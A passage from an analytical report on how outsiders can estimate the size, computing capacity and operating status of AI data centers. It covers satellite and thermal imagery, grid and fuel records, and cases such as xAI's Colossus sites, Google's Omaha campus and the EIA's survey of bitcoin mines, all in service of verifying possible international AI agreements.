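The 300 MW is the combined supply from three substations. In July 2024, the utility labeled one as 8 MW and a planned second one as 150 MW. A third, about as large as the second, later appeared in the images, so an analyst could infer that it would also supply about 150 MW. In May 2025, the utility said that xAI was receiving 8 MW from the first substation and 142 MW from the second, and that it expected to provide another 150 MW through a new one in the fall. The inference was right, but it relied on the utility's published capacity for a similar substation nearby.

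Colossus is a limited test of the cooling model because the estimated range of 200 to 500 MW is consistent with many possible capacities, though it does rule out 100 MW or 1 GW. The 300 MW grid supply also excludes power that xAI can generate itself. Cleanview, which tracks data-center projects, counted 12 gas turbines in a May 2026 image and estimated their combined capacity at about 198 MW. If xAI ran them all on top of the full grid supply, the site would have about 498 MW, near the top of the range. If the turbines are only backup, 300 MW is the better figure to compare with the estimate.

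Colossus 2 is a better example of what the method can do. Elon Musk claimed in January 2026 that the site had reached 1 GW, but Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling. Even if the true capacity had been twice that, it would have been only 700 MW. SemiAnalysis put the site at 0.4 GW that month, according to *Colossus Илона Маска растёт на глазах* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images, so the two estimates aren't fully independent, but they are close to each other and far below Musk's figure.

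### Why megawatts do not fix computing capacity

Google's Omaha site has 237 MW of IT power, 1.4 times as much as Horinger, but Epoch AI estimates its computing capacity at 199,000 H100-equivalents, about 2.5 times as much. The ratios differ because Epoch AI assumes the two sites use different chips. The following table breaks down its estimates for both sites, with computing capacity divided by IT power in the last column.

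| Buildings | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents | Per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, Buildings 1, 4 and 5 | June 2025 to August 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| Horinger, Building 6 | February 2028 (projected) | 135 MW | 37,000 | 270 |
| Omaha, Building 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 510 |
| Omaha, Building 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 610 |
| Omaha, Building 3 | June 2026 (estimated) | 79 MW | 111,000 | 1,410 |
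| Omaha, Building 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| Omaha, Building 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 | 5,080 |

All five buildings at Omaha have the same IT power, but the last has ten times the estimated computing capacity of the first. Epoch AI assumes that a building contains the chips its owner was acquiring about three months before it opened, so it assigns newer, more efficient Google TPUs to later buildings. The figures for Buildings 4 and 5 are especially speculative because their land was still empty in May 2026.

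Most of Omaha's advantage over Horinger also comes from one building, Building 3. Omaha's first two buildings average about 560 H100-equivalents per MW, only 17% more than Horinger. If Building 3 contained the same chips as Building 2, the site would have 136,000 H100-equivalents instead of 199,000. Google could also replace the chips in an older building, and satellite images might not show the change.

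Huawei's chips explain why Horinger has so little computing capacity for its power. Cottier and Bye point out that US export controls have left Huawei behind Nvidia in both performance and efficiency. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* describes a Huawei system that connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. The system outperforms Nvidia's 72-GPU rack but uses about four times the power.

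Chip efficiency also accounts for much of the gap in computing capacity between Horinger and Colossus 2. Horinger has about 18% of the IT power of Colossus 2 but only 7% of its computing capacity. Xataka, citing SemiAnalysis, says recent Nvidia chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's. If Horinger secretly contained them, it would have roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents, and its cooling towers could look exactly the same. Huawei's ownership and its server documents make this unlikely at Horinger, but an analyst would have much less evidence about the chips at a site whose owner was unknown.

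Newer chips don't always provide more computing capacity per megawatt. Epoch AI expects Horinger's Building 6 to use Huawei's Ascend 950DT, and its projections imply only about 270 H100-equivalents per MW. One possible reason is that this unit measures only peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out, a chip's usefulness also depends on its memory and software. The unit can also overstate a chip's performance. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* reports that the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance at running models, compared with 76% on paper. On that basis, Horinger's 105,000 910Cs would match about 63,000 H100s at this task.

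Computing capacity per megawatt is rising at the largest sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months, while the record for power doubles every ten. These rates imply that computing capacity per megawatt at the record-holding sites doubles about every 23 months.

The power needed for a given level of computing is falling. 100,000 H100-equivalents require about 200 MW with the chips assumed for Omaha's Building 1, about 71 MW with those assumed for Building 3, and only about 20 MW with those projected for Building 5. A rule that used megawatts as a proxy for computing capacity would need regular updates, and an important site could eventually fit in a converted warehouse.

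### How far the skeptics are right

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz doubted in late 2024 that images could reveal much about the chips' type, number or power use. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can still verify construction and visible equipment, and support broad estimates of capacity.

Skeptics are right that the type of chip can't be identified from outside a site. Epoch AI gets it from company statements, sales records and the date a building opened. At Omaha, estimates of computing capacity vary tenfold depending on which chip is assumed.

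Analysts cannot count chips from above, but they can estimate a maximum from a site's IT power. Among the leading sites of late 2026, the highest ratio of computing capacity to power is about 1,240 H100-equivalents per MW. A site with 170 MW of IT power could therefore have up to about 210,000 H100-equivalents, or more if its chips are better than those at the leading sites. It could also have far fewer, or none, because the racks could be partly or completely empty.

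Their argument is weakest on how much power a site could use. Epoch AI published its data-center hub a year after they wrote, and its estimates are usually good enough to tell a 100 MW site from a 300 MW one. Actual consumption is harder to estimate because an ordinary image doesn't show how fast the fans are turning or how hard the chips are working.

The federation concedes much of this in its reply. It recommends images for checking construction and visible infrastructure "rather than for measuring compute or internal activities." The remaining disagreement is mostly about how useful an upper limit is. An upper limit was enough to challenge Musk's claim about Colossus 2, because the claim was far above it. It would be much less useful for checking compliance with a cap on computing capacity, because an owner could install more efficient chips without adding any fans. The upper limit also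 holds only if the analyst has seen all of the cooling equipment, which is least likely at a site whose owner is trying to hide it.

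## How can an observer tell whether a site is running?

A finished data center can sit idle while its owner waits for chips or electricity, and in an ordinary satellite image it may look the same before and after it starts running. Heat is usually the best sign that it is running. A thermal image can show which cooling units, transformers and turbines are warm, but it gives a poor estimate of how much power the site is using.

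### What a thermal image measures

Surfaces emit more infrared radiation as they get hotter, and software converts what the camera records to a temperature. The relationship is:

Radiated power per square meter = ε × σ × T⁴

T is the temperature in kelvins and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity, ε, is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the material. It is above 0.9 for most paint and concrete but can be below 0.2 for bare metal, so a bare metal part looks colder than it is.

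A surface near 300 K (27 °C) radiates about 6 more watts per square meter for each degree it warms. Suppose a 100 MW site has 10 hectares of roofs and equipment, and running the computers warms all of it by 5 °C. The site then radiates about 3 MW more (100,000 m² × 5 °C × 6 W/m² per °C). It loses most of the other 97 MW through moving air and evaporation. A satellite's thermal camera records little of that heat because clear air is largely transparent at the wavelengths the camera detects.

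An analyst can't multiply the 3 MW by a fixed factor to get the total heat output, because faster fans can carry away more heat without the equipment getting hotter. About 4,000 cubic meters of air per second, warmed by 10 °C, removes 50 MW. Twice the airflow removes 100 MW with the same warming, and the two thermal images might look almost identical.

An observer can more easily see which units are on than how hard they are running. If half of a site's chillers are warm and the rest are as cold as a nearby empty building, part of the site is probably idle, but the warm half could be running at full load or at a fraction of it.

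Heat doesn't identify the computers either, because a bitcoin mine warms its cooling equipment just as an AI data center does. Contractors also often test a new hall's cooling with electric heaters, called load banks, so warm chillers don't prove that any chips have arrived.

### Why resolution matters

A cooling array is small compared with the pixels of the free thermal satellites. Each pixel records roughly the average of everything inside it, so a small hot object raises the temperature of a large pixel only slightly:

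Rise in pixel temperature = (area of hot equipment ÷ area of pixel) × temperature difference

The table applies this to a 1,000-square-meter cooling array that is 10 °C hotter than its surroundings and lies within one of the larger pixels.

| Instrument | Pixel width | Revisit | Effect of the array |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODIS (NASA) | 500 m in an enhanced product | Daily | One pixel warms by 0.04 °C |
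| Landsat | 100 m | 16 days per satellite | One pixel warms by 1 °C |
| ECOSTRESS, on the International Space Station | 70 m | About 4 days | One pixel warms by 2 °C |
| HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | Daily, according to the seller | About 80 pixels warm by 10 °C |

The Landsat signal would be easy to miss. *HeatMat* (2026), a paper on simulating heat in cities, gives the accuracy of Landsat temperatures as about 3 °C. If the array straddled four pixels, each might warm by only a quarter of a degree. Some of the error affects the whole image equally, so an analyst could reduce it by comparing the site with its neighbors. Averaging many images would also help, but one Landsat satellite passes only about 23 times a year, and 70% cloud cover would leave about seven clear images.

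Free thermal images are more promising for the largest sites. At the airflow assumed in the first section, air cooling needs 1,600 square meters of fan openings for 100 MW and 16,000 for 1,000 MW. The larger figure exceeds the area of one Landsat thermal pixel, although the openings would be spread over several buildings.

Satellites can sometimes detect the heat that a site discharges into water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) cites research that used satellites to follow warm water from a 5,900 MW nuclear plant in South Korea for up to 100 km. The plant releases its water at the surface from a single point. The paper argues that an underwater data center of 150 to 200 MW would be much harder to find, because it would warm the surface by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C. A small river would warm more, by about 2.4 °C if 100 MW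 of heat entered a flow of 10 cubic meters per second, but a river that size is usually much narrower than a Landsat pixel.

### How sun, wind and season mislead

An idle building can look hot at noon because the sun heats it. Midday sun can deliver about 1,000 watts per square meter, or up to 100 MW over 10 hectares, which is as much as the example site consumes. A pale roof reflects much of this sunlight, but asphalt and dark equipment absorb it. Andy Masley, a blogger who has written about the environmental effects of AI, estimates that built surfaces are 20 to 35 °C hotter than grass on a sunny day.

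Night images are easier to interpret, although concrete and asphalt keep releasing stored heat after sunset. According to *Partial recovery of meter-scale surface weather* (2026), a study of local temperatures using ECOSTRESS data, surface and air temperatures are more closely correlated at night. The World Meteorological Organization's *Satellite* database lists HotSat-2 as crossing the equator northbound at 12:00 local time. Its southbound crossing should therefore be around midnight, which is the better time to look for a running data center.

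HotSat-2 records wavelengths of about 3.7 to 5 micrometers. In the middle of that range, a surface near 300 K gets about 4% brighter with each degree of warming, compared with about 1.5% at 11 micrometers, so small temperature differences are easier to detect. By day, the image also contains reflected sunlight. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* notes that measuring the absolute temperature of the sea requires two channels, near 11 and 12 micrometers, to correct for water vapor in the atmosphere. Both are outside HotSat-2's range. An analyst can largely ignore water vapor when comparing two chillers in one image, but not when comparing an image from January with one from July.

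Wind can cool a chiller's casing even when its workload stays the same. If the casing gives off 100 watts per square meter and loses 10 watts per square meter for each degree it is warmer than the air, it will be 10 °C warmer than the air. If wind raises that loss to 25 watts per square meter for each degree, the casing will be only 4 °C warmer.

The season affects which cooling equipment runs as well as the background. In cold weather, many sites can cool their water without running the chillers' compressors, and some fans may slow down or stop. A cooling tower may look cooler than a sunlit roof because evaporation keeps it near the temperature of the water. It is safest to compare night images of the same equipment, taken in similar weather before and after the suspected start.

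### Do data centers warm the land around them?

*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues, 2026), a widely reported preprint that had not been peer reviewed, seemed to show that coarse-resolution satellites could detect when data centers start operating. It used MODIS data from 2004 to 2024 to compare land temperatures before and after the opening of 8,472 data centers outside dense urban areas. The average increase was 2.07 °C, with a range of 0.3 to 9.1 °C. The paper reported an increase of 1 °C as far as 4.5 km from the sites and some effect up to 10 km away.

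Waste heat is an unlikely explanation. Masley calculated that if a 100 MW data center put all its heat into the ground within 1.6 km, an area of about 8 square kilometers, each square meter would receive 12.5 watts. Outdoor surfaces lose at least 10 to 15 watts per square meter for each degree of warming, even in a light breeze, so the ground would warm by at most about 1.25 °C. The study reports about 1.5 °C at that distance. Masley estimates that only 2 to 5% of the heat would reach the ground, which would warm it by 0.02 to 0.05 °C.

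Most sites in the study were also much smaller than 100 MW, at around 10 to 20 MW, and predated the AI boom, according to Peter Judge (2026) in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, an analysis for the Uptime Institute. A 15 MW site would cause less than 0.2 °C of warming even if all its heat reached the ground, which is impossible. The institute has an interest in the outcome because it serves the data-center industry, but this calculation doesn't depend on its judgment.

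New roofs and pavement are a better explanation. If they are 20 °C hotter than the grass they replaced, 25,000 square meters of roof and pavement would raise the average temperature of a 500 m pixel by 2 °C. Marinoni and colleagues excluded dense urban areas to reduce the influence of other buildings, but they didn't compare the data centers with warehouses or other new construction nearby.

Masley's explanation is incomplete too, because construction should warm the land over a longer period, whereas the study shows a sudden increase when the data centers opened. He says he can't explain this but suspects the opening dates are unreliable. Comparing data centers with similar warehouses, using Landsat or ECOSTRESS, could help settle the question. For now, a warmer MODIS pixel is better evidence of construction than of operation.

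### What thermal satellites and drones have shown

SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), an article aimed at investors, says that the company's satellites can detect when a data center goes live and that this is "often visible days or weeks before public announcements." SatVu, which operates HotSat-2, says its images show which chillers and substation units are under load. Each image covers 16 square kilometers, enough for a whole campus. The article gives no error rate. It says the monitoring works regardless of weather, but that can't be true of the images themselves because thick cloud blocks infrared radiation.

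SatVu's main example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company says that differences in heat across the cooling systems and electrical yards in its image distinguish the active sections from the dormant ones (Lagonsin, 2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*). This is plausible with 3.5 m pixels, but a comparison with the mine's electricity records would be much stronger evidence.

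The image probably wasn't recent. *SatVu releases first-of-its-kind thermal image revealing true operational activity* (Satellite Evolution Group, December 16, 2025) described it as "near-real-time". But SatVu's first satellite had stopped working in December 2023, according to the European Space Agency's *About HotSat-1*, and HotSat-2 had not yet launched. Unless the image came from another instrument, it was about two years old or more. It could still show what the camera can distinguish, but not what the mine was doing in late 2025.

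HotSat-2's first published images show energy sites. According to SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), the satellite photographed a refinery in Santiago de Cuba on April 25, two days before the Cuban government announced that it had produced fuel from domestic crude. SatVu also says a night image shows a gas-export plant in Australia running at 50% of capacity. Refineries and gas plants have furnaces, turbines and flares that are far hotter than a chiller, so these images don't show that the satellite can measure a data center's load.

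Researchers outside the company have also used its images. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes how a team combined HotSat-1 images with optical images and other open sources and concluded that a dormant North Korean reactor was now likely operational. The reactor is a closer parallel to a secret data center than a refinery is, because its owner wasn't going to confirm that it was running. However, the analysts were checking for activity at a site they already knew about.

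Drones can get much closer. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) describes a March 9, 2026 flight over the cloud company Nebius's data center in Vineland, New Jersey. Industry data listed the first 50 MW building as operational since October 2025. Cooling units covered its roof, but thermal images showed they were uniformly cold, and SynMax concluded that the building wasn't running. The same data listed a second building as operational since February, but workers were still putting up its steel and wall panels.

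SynMax sells these flights and reports no independent check of the result. Still, a 50 MW building running near full load would have to release its heat, even in March, though a small number of servers on test might have escaped notice. The example shows why thermal images are useful in the last stage of construction, when optical images reveal the least. But a drone has to fly near the site, so this method is of little use in a country that doesn't want the site found.

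### The gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Gas turbines are easier to check than chillers because their exhaust is much hotter, around 500 °C. In the wavelengths that HotSat-2 records, a surface at that temperature is hundreds of times as bright as one at 27 °C. The turbines at xAI's sites in and near Memphis also show how far an image can settle a dispute about what a company is doing.

Thermal images can show how many of a site's turbines are running when the images are taken. An optical aerial photograph of xAI's first Colossus site, which the Federation of American Scientists dates to March 31, 2025, shows 35 turbines, but some could have been spares in storage. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group that had requested the flight to check the turbines, therefore also published thermal images that spring, in which it counted at least 33 turbines giving off heat.

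After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. It received approval for 15 permanent ones in July 2025, and a satellite image from October 19 showed 12. The federation concludes that xAI was keeping to its allowance. The image supports this for the number of turbines, but it couldn't show whether their emissions were within the permitted limits.

A similar dispute then began across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI installed turbines to supply Colossus 2. This time the main disagreement was over whether the turbines needed permits at all, and xAI argued that they were exempt as mobile equipment. In July 2025, the state's environmental regulator had written that it understood the turbines would be "mobile" and "temporary" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer. The federal Environmental Protection Agency took the opposite view of the exemption in January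 2026, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

The civil rights organization NAACP sued over xAI's Colossus 2 turbines on April 14, 2026. In its complaint, as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026), the NAACP alleges that xAI installed turbines between August and December 2025 without the necessary permits, and that by April 7, 2026, the site had at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW.

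Meanwhile, the state had approved a permanent plant. Insider.gr's *Μισισιπής*, a Greek report based on CNBC's coverage, says xAI received a permit for 41 turbines on March 10, 2026. Local groups asked the state to revoke the permit, arguing that the regulator had used inaccurate pollution estimates. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026) puts the number of turbines at 59 in July. It reports that in August the company said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted plant, which could take at least a year.

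The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's case on national security grounds, since the military uses xAI's models. Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19. On October 30 she also rejected xAI's own motion and ruled that the turbines weren't "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan. Jones (2026), in *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*, stresses that the violations are still only alleged and that the October 30 ruling only allows the claims to proceed. The court had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction.

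Images could show that the turbines were there, and repeated images that the trailers hadn't moved for months, but neither could settle whether a turbine on a parked trailer counts as mobile. The parties to an international agreement on data centers would likewise need to define a violation before they could use images to prove one.

### Other signs of operation

Spinning fan blades can look smeared in an otherwise sharp satellite image, depending on the camera's exposure time. The blade tips of a 5.5 m fan turning 150 times a minute move at about 43 meters per second. In a hundredth of a second they travel 43 cm, enough to blur them at 30 cm per pixel, but in a thousandth of a second they travel only 4 cm. A fan that looks sharp may therefore be spinning, while one that looks blurred may just be out of focus or under a grille. Wind can also turn an idle fan. The fans on air-cooled chillers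 are usually too small for their blades to be visible by satellite.

**Vapor plumes.** The moist air from a cooling tower forms a white plume when it mixes with cold or humid air. A plume directly above the fans is good evidence that the tower is working, provided it isn't actually a small cloud or steam from a neighboring factory. A missing plume is much weaker evidence that the site is idle, because the vapor stays invisible on a warm, dry day and air-cooled chillers don't produce any.

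Gas turbines and diesel generators emit nitrogen dioxide, which satellites can measure from the sunlight it absorbs. The European instrument TROPOMI does this daily, but each pixel covers about 3.5 by 5.5 km. According to the complaint over Southaven, the 27 turbines there could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Southaven is a suburb of Memphis, so an analyst would have to separate these emissions from those of traffic and other industry, probably by averaging many days of data and accounting for the wind. A turbine plant in an empty region should be easier to notice. A site on grid power emits almost no nitrogen dioxide except when it runs its generators, and pollution controls can remove most of the gas from turbine exhaust.

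**Night lights.** Night images show only outdoor lighting, because computers don't light up the outside of a building. The free images from the American VIIRS instruments have pixels about 750 m across. New lights on previously dark land can help date a project, but they may come from floodlights during construction, and a warehouse or prison can be as bright as a data center. Snow and moonlight make the ground brighter, and an operator can switch the lights off.

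The Federation of American Scientists considers parked vehicles weak evidence of operation because they show only that people are on site. They could be electricians finishing the building, and a running data center needs few staff. At Colossus, an unpaved lot full of what were probably mobile containers suggested that construction or upgrades continued after the computers were running. The parked cars at Abilene were useful evidence mainly because they were consistent with the developer's announcement.

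## What do electricity grids and fuel supplies reveal?

A data center gets its power from a utility or from delivered fuel, so the supplier has a record of it. Some of these records are public in open countries and can point an analyst to a site before construction begins. Outsiders studying a closed country have to rely on the physical traces of power lines, pipelines and fuel deliveries.

### A large, flat load

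Most commercial buildings use much more electricity by day than at night. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe a data center's load as high, continuous and nearly the same around the clock. Engineers measure this flatness as a load factor:

Load factor = average power ÷ highest power

A data center that averages 80 MW and peaks at 90 MW has a load factor of 89%, compared with 59% for an office complex that draws 10 MW for ten hours a day and 3 MW for the other fourteen.

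Several other kinds of user have flat loads too.

| User | Load | How it differs from an AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mine | Flat, but often drops for hours when electricity is expensive | Machines often sit in containers or simple sheds with little backup power |
| Aluminum smelter | Very flat, often hundreds of megawatts | Raw material arrives and metal leaves in bulk |
| Chip plant | Flat | Regular deliveries of gases and chemicals, and heavy water use |
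| Cold store | Fairly flat, higher in hot weather, usually a few megawatts | Truck docks along the walls |

Shipments can help tell these users apart. At about 14 megawatt-hours per ton of aluminum, a 100 MW smelter produces roughly 60,000 tons a year and needs about 120,000 tons of alumina, its raw material. If shipments in and out are far below these amounts, the load isn't a smelter. A bitcoin mine is harder to rule out because, like a data center, it ships no product.

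Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a utility would notice a continuous 10 MW load but couldn't identify it as AI from its size alone. They say such a load could also come from a paper mill, chemical plant, hospital or university campus.

### Power swings during AI training

AI training can add rapid swings to a data center's otherwise flat load. An ordinary cloud data center runs millions of small jobs, so its total power use changes over minutes or hours. In training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then wait while they exchange results. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a large cluster's power use may fall by 80 to 95% in a fraction of a second, and may do so every few seconds. Power use also drops when the cluster pauses to save its progress. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) explains that running a finished model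 causes smaller swings because fewer servers work in step.

These swings could in principle distinguish AI training from a smelter or a mine, but there are few public measurements of them. The review *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) found that almost all of the simulation studies it covered use load profiles that are synthetic or derived from equipment telemetry. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a real measurement by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid reliability standards. NERC recorded a 50 MW block of a 200 MW training site changing its load at up to 1.9 times its reference power per second, for about a quarter of a second. If the reference is the block's own 50 MW, the load changed by about 24 MW.

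Steel mills also cause fast swings in power demand. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) cites a Texas reliability official who compared the mills' load profiles to those of AI data centers. Data-center operators also have reason to smooth the swings, which can damage their equipment. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that gives the chips filler work during gaps in computation, so a steady load is not evidence against AI training.

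Hourly load figures would hide the swings in a data center's power use. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) proposes looking for them in the readings that grid operators collect in their control rooms. If one training job runs across several campuses, the paper argues, their loads will swing in the same rhythm, which could link sites with no other visible connection. But grid operators don't normally publish these readings.

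### Public records in an open country

Developers often ask for a grid connection years before a site opens. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) reports that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was tracking 63 GW of requests from large users in 2024 and about 226 GW in December 2025. Data centers accounted for about 73% of the later figure. Developers are unlikely to build everything requested, since 226 GW is nearly half of average US electricity use. Some ask several utilities about the same project and build wherever they can get power first. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy has called for continuous tracking of whether each project enters service or is delayed, reduced or canceled.

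Totals like these show where demand may grow but don't identify individual sites. Utility filings can be more specific, because a utility usually has to justify a new substation or special rate to a regulator. The customer may appear only under a code name, but the filing can still give a location and a number of megawatts.

Air permits are often even better for finding a site. They typically give an address and list the number and size of the turbines or generators, including diesel backup. However, they show what an owner is allowed to install, which can differ from what it actually installs, as the dispute over xAI's turbines showed.

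A company that wants to build an interstate gas pipeline needs federal approval, and its application shows the route and capacity. Interstate operators also have to publish the volumes scheduled for delivery at each point on their system, so an analyst may be able to see when a new power plant starts burning gas. Pipelines that stay within one state, as many do in Texas, are generally exempt from these rules.

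Regional electricity statistics can show that data centers have arrived in an area. In Oregon, their share of electricity use rose from about 3% to about 23% in a decade, and they account for 96% of the growth in the state's electricity sales since 2020, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026). An increase that large would be obvious even to someone who didn't know Oregon had data centers, but they couldn't use it to work out which buildings to look at.

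Statistics for individual power plants can narrow the search much further. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes the output of nearly every power plant in the country. Its *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) describes five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania that had been running well below capacity. Their combined output rose sharply from 2021, when bitcoin miners moved in, and the plants used a growing share of it on site.

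The EIA first learned of these miners from press articles and company reports, then used the data to confirm and measure their activity. An analyst could still search all plants for the same pattern. An underused plant that starts running steadily while sending a smaller share of its power to the grid probably has a large new customer next door.

### The EIA's count of bitcoin mines

Bitcoin mines provide a rare test of how well a government can find large, steady electricity loads in its own country. By early 2024, the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) had identified 137 mines. It found maximum power figures for 101 of them, totaling 10,275 MW, and had both location and capacity for only 52.

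The EIA compiled the list of mines from trade publications, company financial reports, news articles, internet searches and miners' replies to letters from members of Congress, not by looking for flat loads in electricity data. Yet the 101 mines averaged about 102 MW each, the size of a large data center. Their sizes varied widely, and two mines at a former aluminum smelter in Rockdale, Texas, could each require up to 500 MW.

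The EIA publishes some of the world's most detailed electricity statistics, yet it depended on press reports to find 100 MW users. Its routine statistics cover power plants and utilities, and it had no meter readings for individual customers to search, so its experience doesn't show that flat loads are impossible to find. The EIA says cryptocurrency mines are hard to identify because they are scattered among millions of customers, they move in search of cheap power, and information about their consumption is often missing or unclear.

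The EIA checked its total against a separate estimate based on global bitcoin mining. If the mines ran at 80% of capacity, they would use about 70 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) a year. This falls within the global method's range of 25 to 91 TWh, but the top of that range is 21 TWh higher, so the EIA could have missed the equivalent of about 24 mines running at 100 MW around the clock.

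To get better figures, the EIA obtained emergency approval in January 2024 for a mandatory monthly survey. The survey covered 82 mining companies, according to *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey* (Rowe, 2024). The mining company Riot Platforms and the industry association Texas Blockchain Council sued on February 22. Baker McKenzie's *To end a lawsuit Department of Energy agrees to halt its survey* (2024) quotes their complaint of "invasive government data collection." A judge temporarily blocked the survey on February 23. On March 1, the EIA agreed to end it and destroy the answers it had already received, the American Public Power Association reported.

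In March 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) announced three voluntary pilot surveys of data-center energy use, after identifying 196 companies that operated data centers in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). Its head, Tristan Abbey, called data centers a part of the economy "that we don't have a lot of visibility into," according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*.

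In November 2026, the EIA proposed an annual survey of every US data center with at least 1 MW of IT capacity. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) says the agency expects about 1,400 responses a year but doesn't state in its notice whether answering will be mandatory. The EIA would publish the results only as totals, so the survey would do little to help outsiders find a particular site.

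Grid regulators are also starting to collect the names of large users. In July 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to revise its rules by the end of the year so that operators of large computing loads must register, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026). The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) reports that the commission has since approved requiring utilities to report users of 50 MW or more to a registry, and that a bill Congress passed on December 1 would add computing sites to the EIA's regular utility survey. A government with such a registry would find it much harder to overlook a 100 MW site on its own grid.

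### How much does 100 MW stand out?

A site that draws 100 MW all year uses 0.876 TWh (100 MW × 8,760 hours). The table compares this with four national totals. The US total starts from the EIA's 3,900 TWh for 2023 and adds 2% a year, the growth rate the agency expects for 2026 and 2027 (Walton, 2026, *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*). The other totals are recent annual levels, rounded.

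| Country | Annual electricity use | Average power | 100 MW as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,100 TWh | 470,000 MW | 0.02% |
| Iceland | 20 TWh | 2,300 MW | 4% |
| Mongolia | 11 TWh | 1,300 MW | 8% |
| Chad | 0.4 TWh | 46 MW | More than 200% |

In the United States, a single 100 MW site is far too small to find in the national total. Growth of 2% adds about 9,400 MW a year, as much as 94 such sites would use. In Mongolia, growth of 5% would add about 65 MW, so one site would equal a year and a half of normal growth. Chad's public grid couldn't supply the site, so the owner would have to build a power plant.

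Outsiders may not notice a data center even if it uses a large share of a country's electricity. Aluminum smelters use about two-thirds of Iceland's electricity, and if one shut down part of its production, a new data center could take over the power without changing the national total. But engineers at a small utility would know about a customer that used 4 or 8% of the country's electricity. To keep such a site secret, they would have to stay silent and the statistics would have to go unpublished.

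### Sites that make their own power

The Congressional Research Service reports that 11 bitcoin-mining operators in New York use about 7.7 TWh a year, about a fifth of it from generators at the mines. On-site generation is spreading among US data centers. The Institute for Energy Research's *Despite Hype, the Top 10 Data Center States Averaged 14.46¢ Per Kwh* cites a Cleanview analysis that found at least 46 data centers, with a combined capacity of 56 GW, taking this approach. It also reports that nearly half of the power plants under construction in Texas will serve data centers without connecting to the regional grid. Plans for Meta's site in El Paso call for 813 modular generators.

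Such sites are missing from the grid's load figures, but an analyst can look for their power plants instead. The following table shows what supplying 100 MW around the clock would require, assuming that gas turbines and coal plants convert 35% of the fuel's energy into electricity, diesel engines convert 40%, and solar panels average a quarter of their maximum output.

| Supply | What 100 MW requires | What an observer could see |
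|---|---|---|
| Gas | 650,000 cubic meters a day | A pipeline route, a metering station and hot exhaust stacks |
| Diesel | 600,000 liters a day, or 20 tanker trucks | Storage tanks and constant traffic |
| Coal | 1,000 tons a day | A coal pile, a tall stack and a railway or busy road |
| Solar with batteries | 400 MW of panels on about 8 square kilometers, and at least 1,400 megawatt-hours of storage | Panels that are obvious even in free 10 m images |
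| Hydropower | No fuel | A dam, and a power line from it to the site |

Diesel is impractical for a secret site of this size, because 20 trucks a day would be easy to notice and a blocked road would soon shut the computers down. A buried gas pipeline is less conspicuous, but its construction usually clears a strip 20 to 30 meters wide, or two to three Sentinel-2 pixels, which may stay visible for years. Solar power avoids fuel deliveries, but the panels would cover far more land than the data center.

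A data center is easier to hide next to an existing power source, where its substation, transmission lines and cooling equipment would all have an innocent explanation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists placing a data center in a power plant as a way to evade energy monitoring. A hydroelectric dam needs no fuel deliveries, so the main sign of a data center there might be a drop in the power the dam sends to the grid or to a neighboring country.

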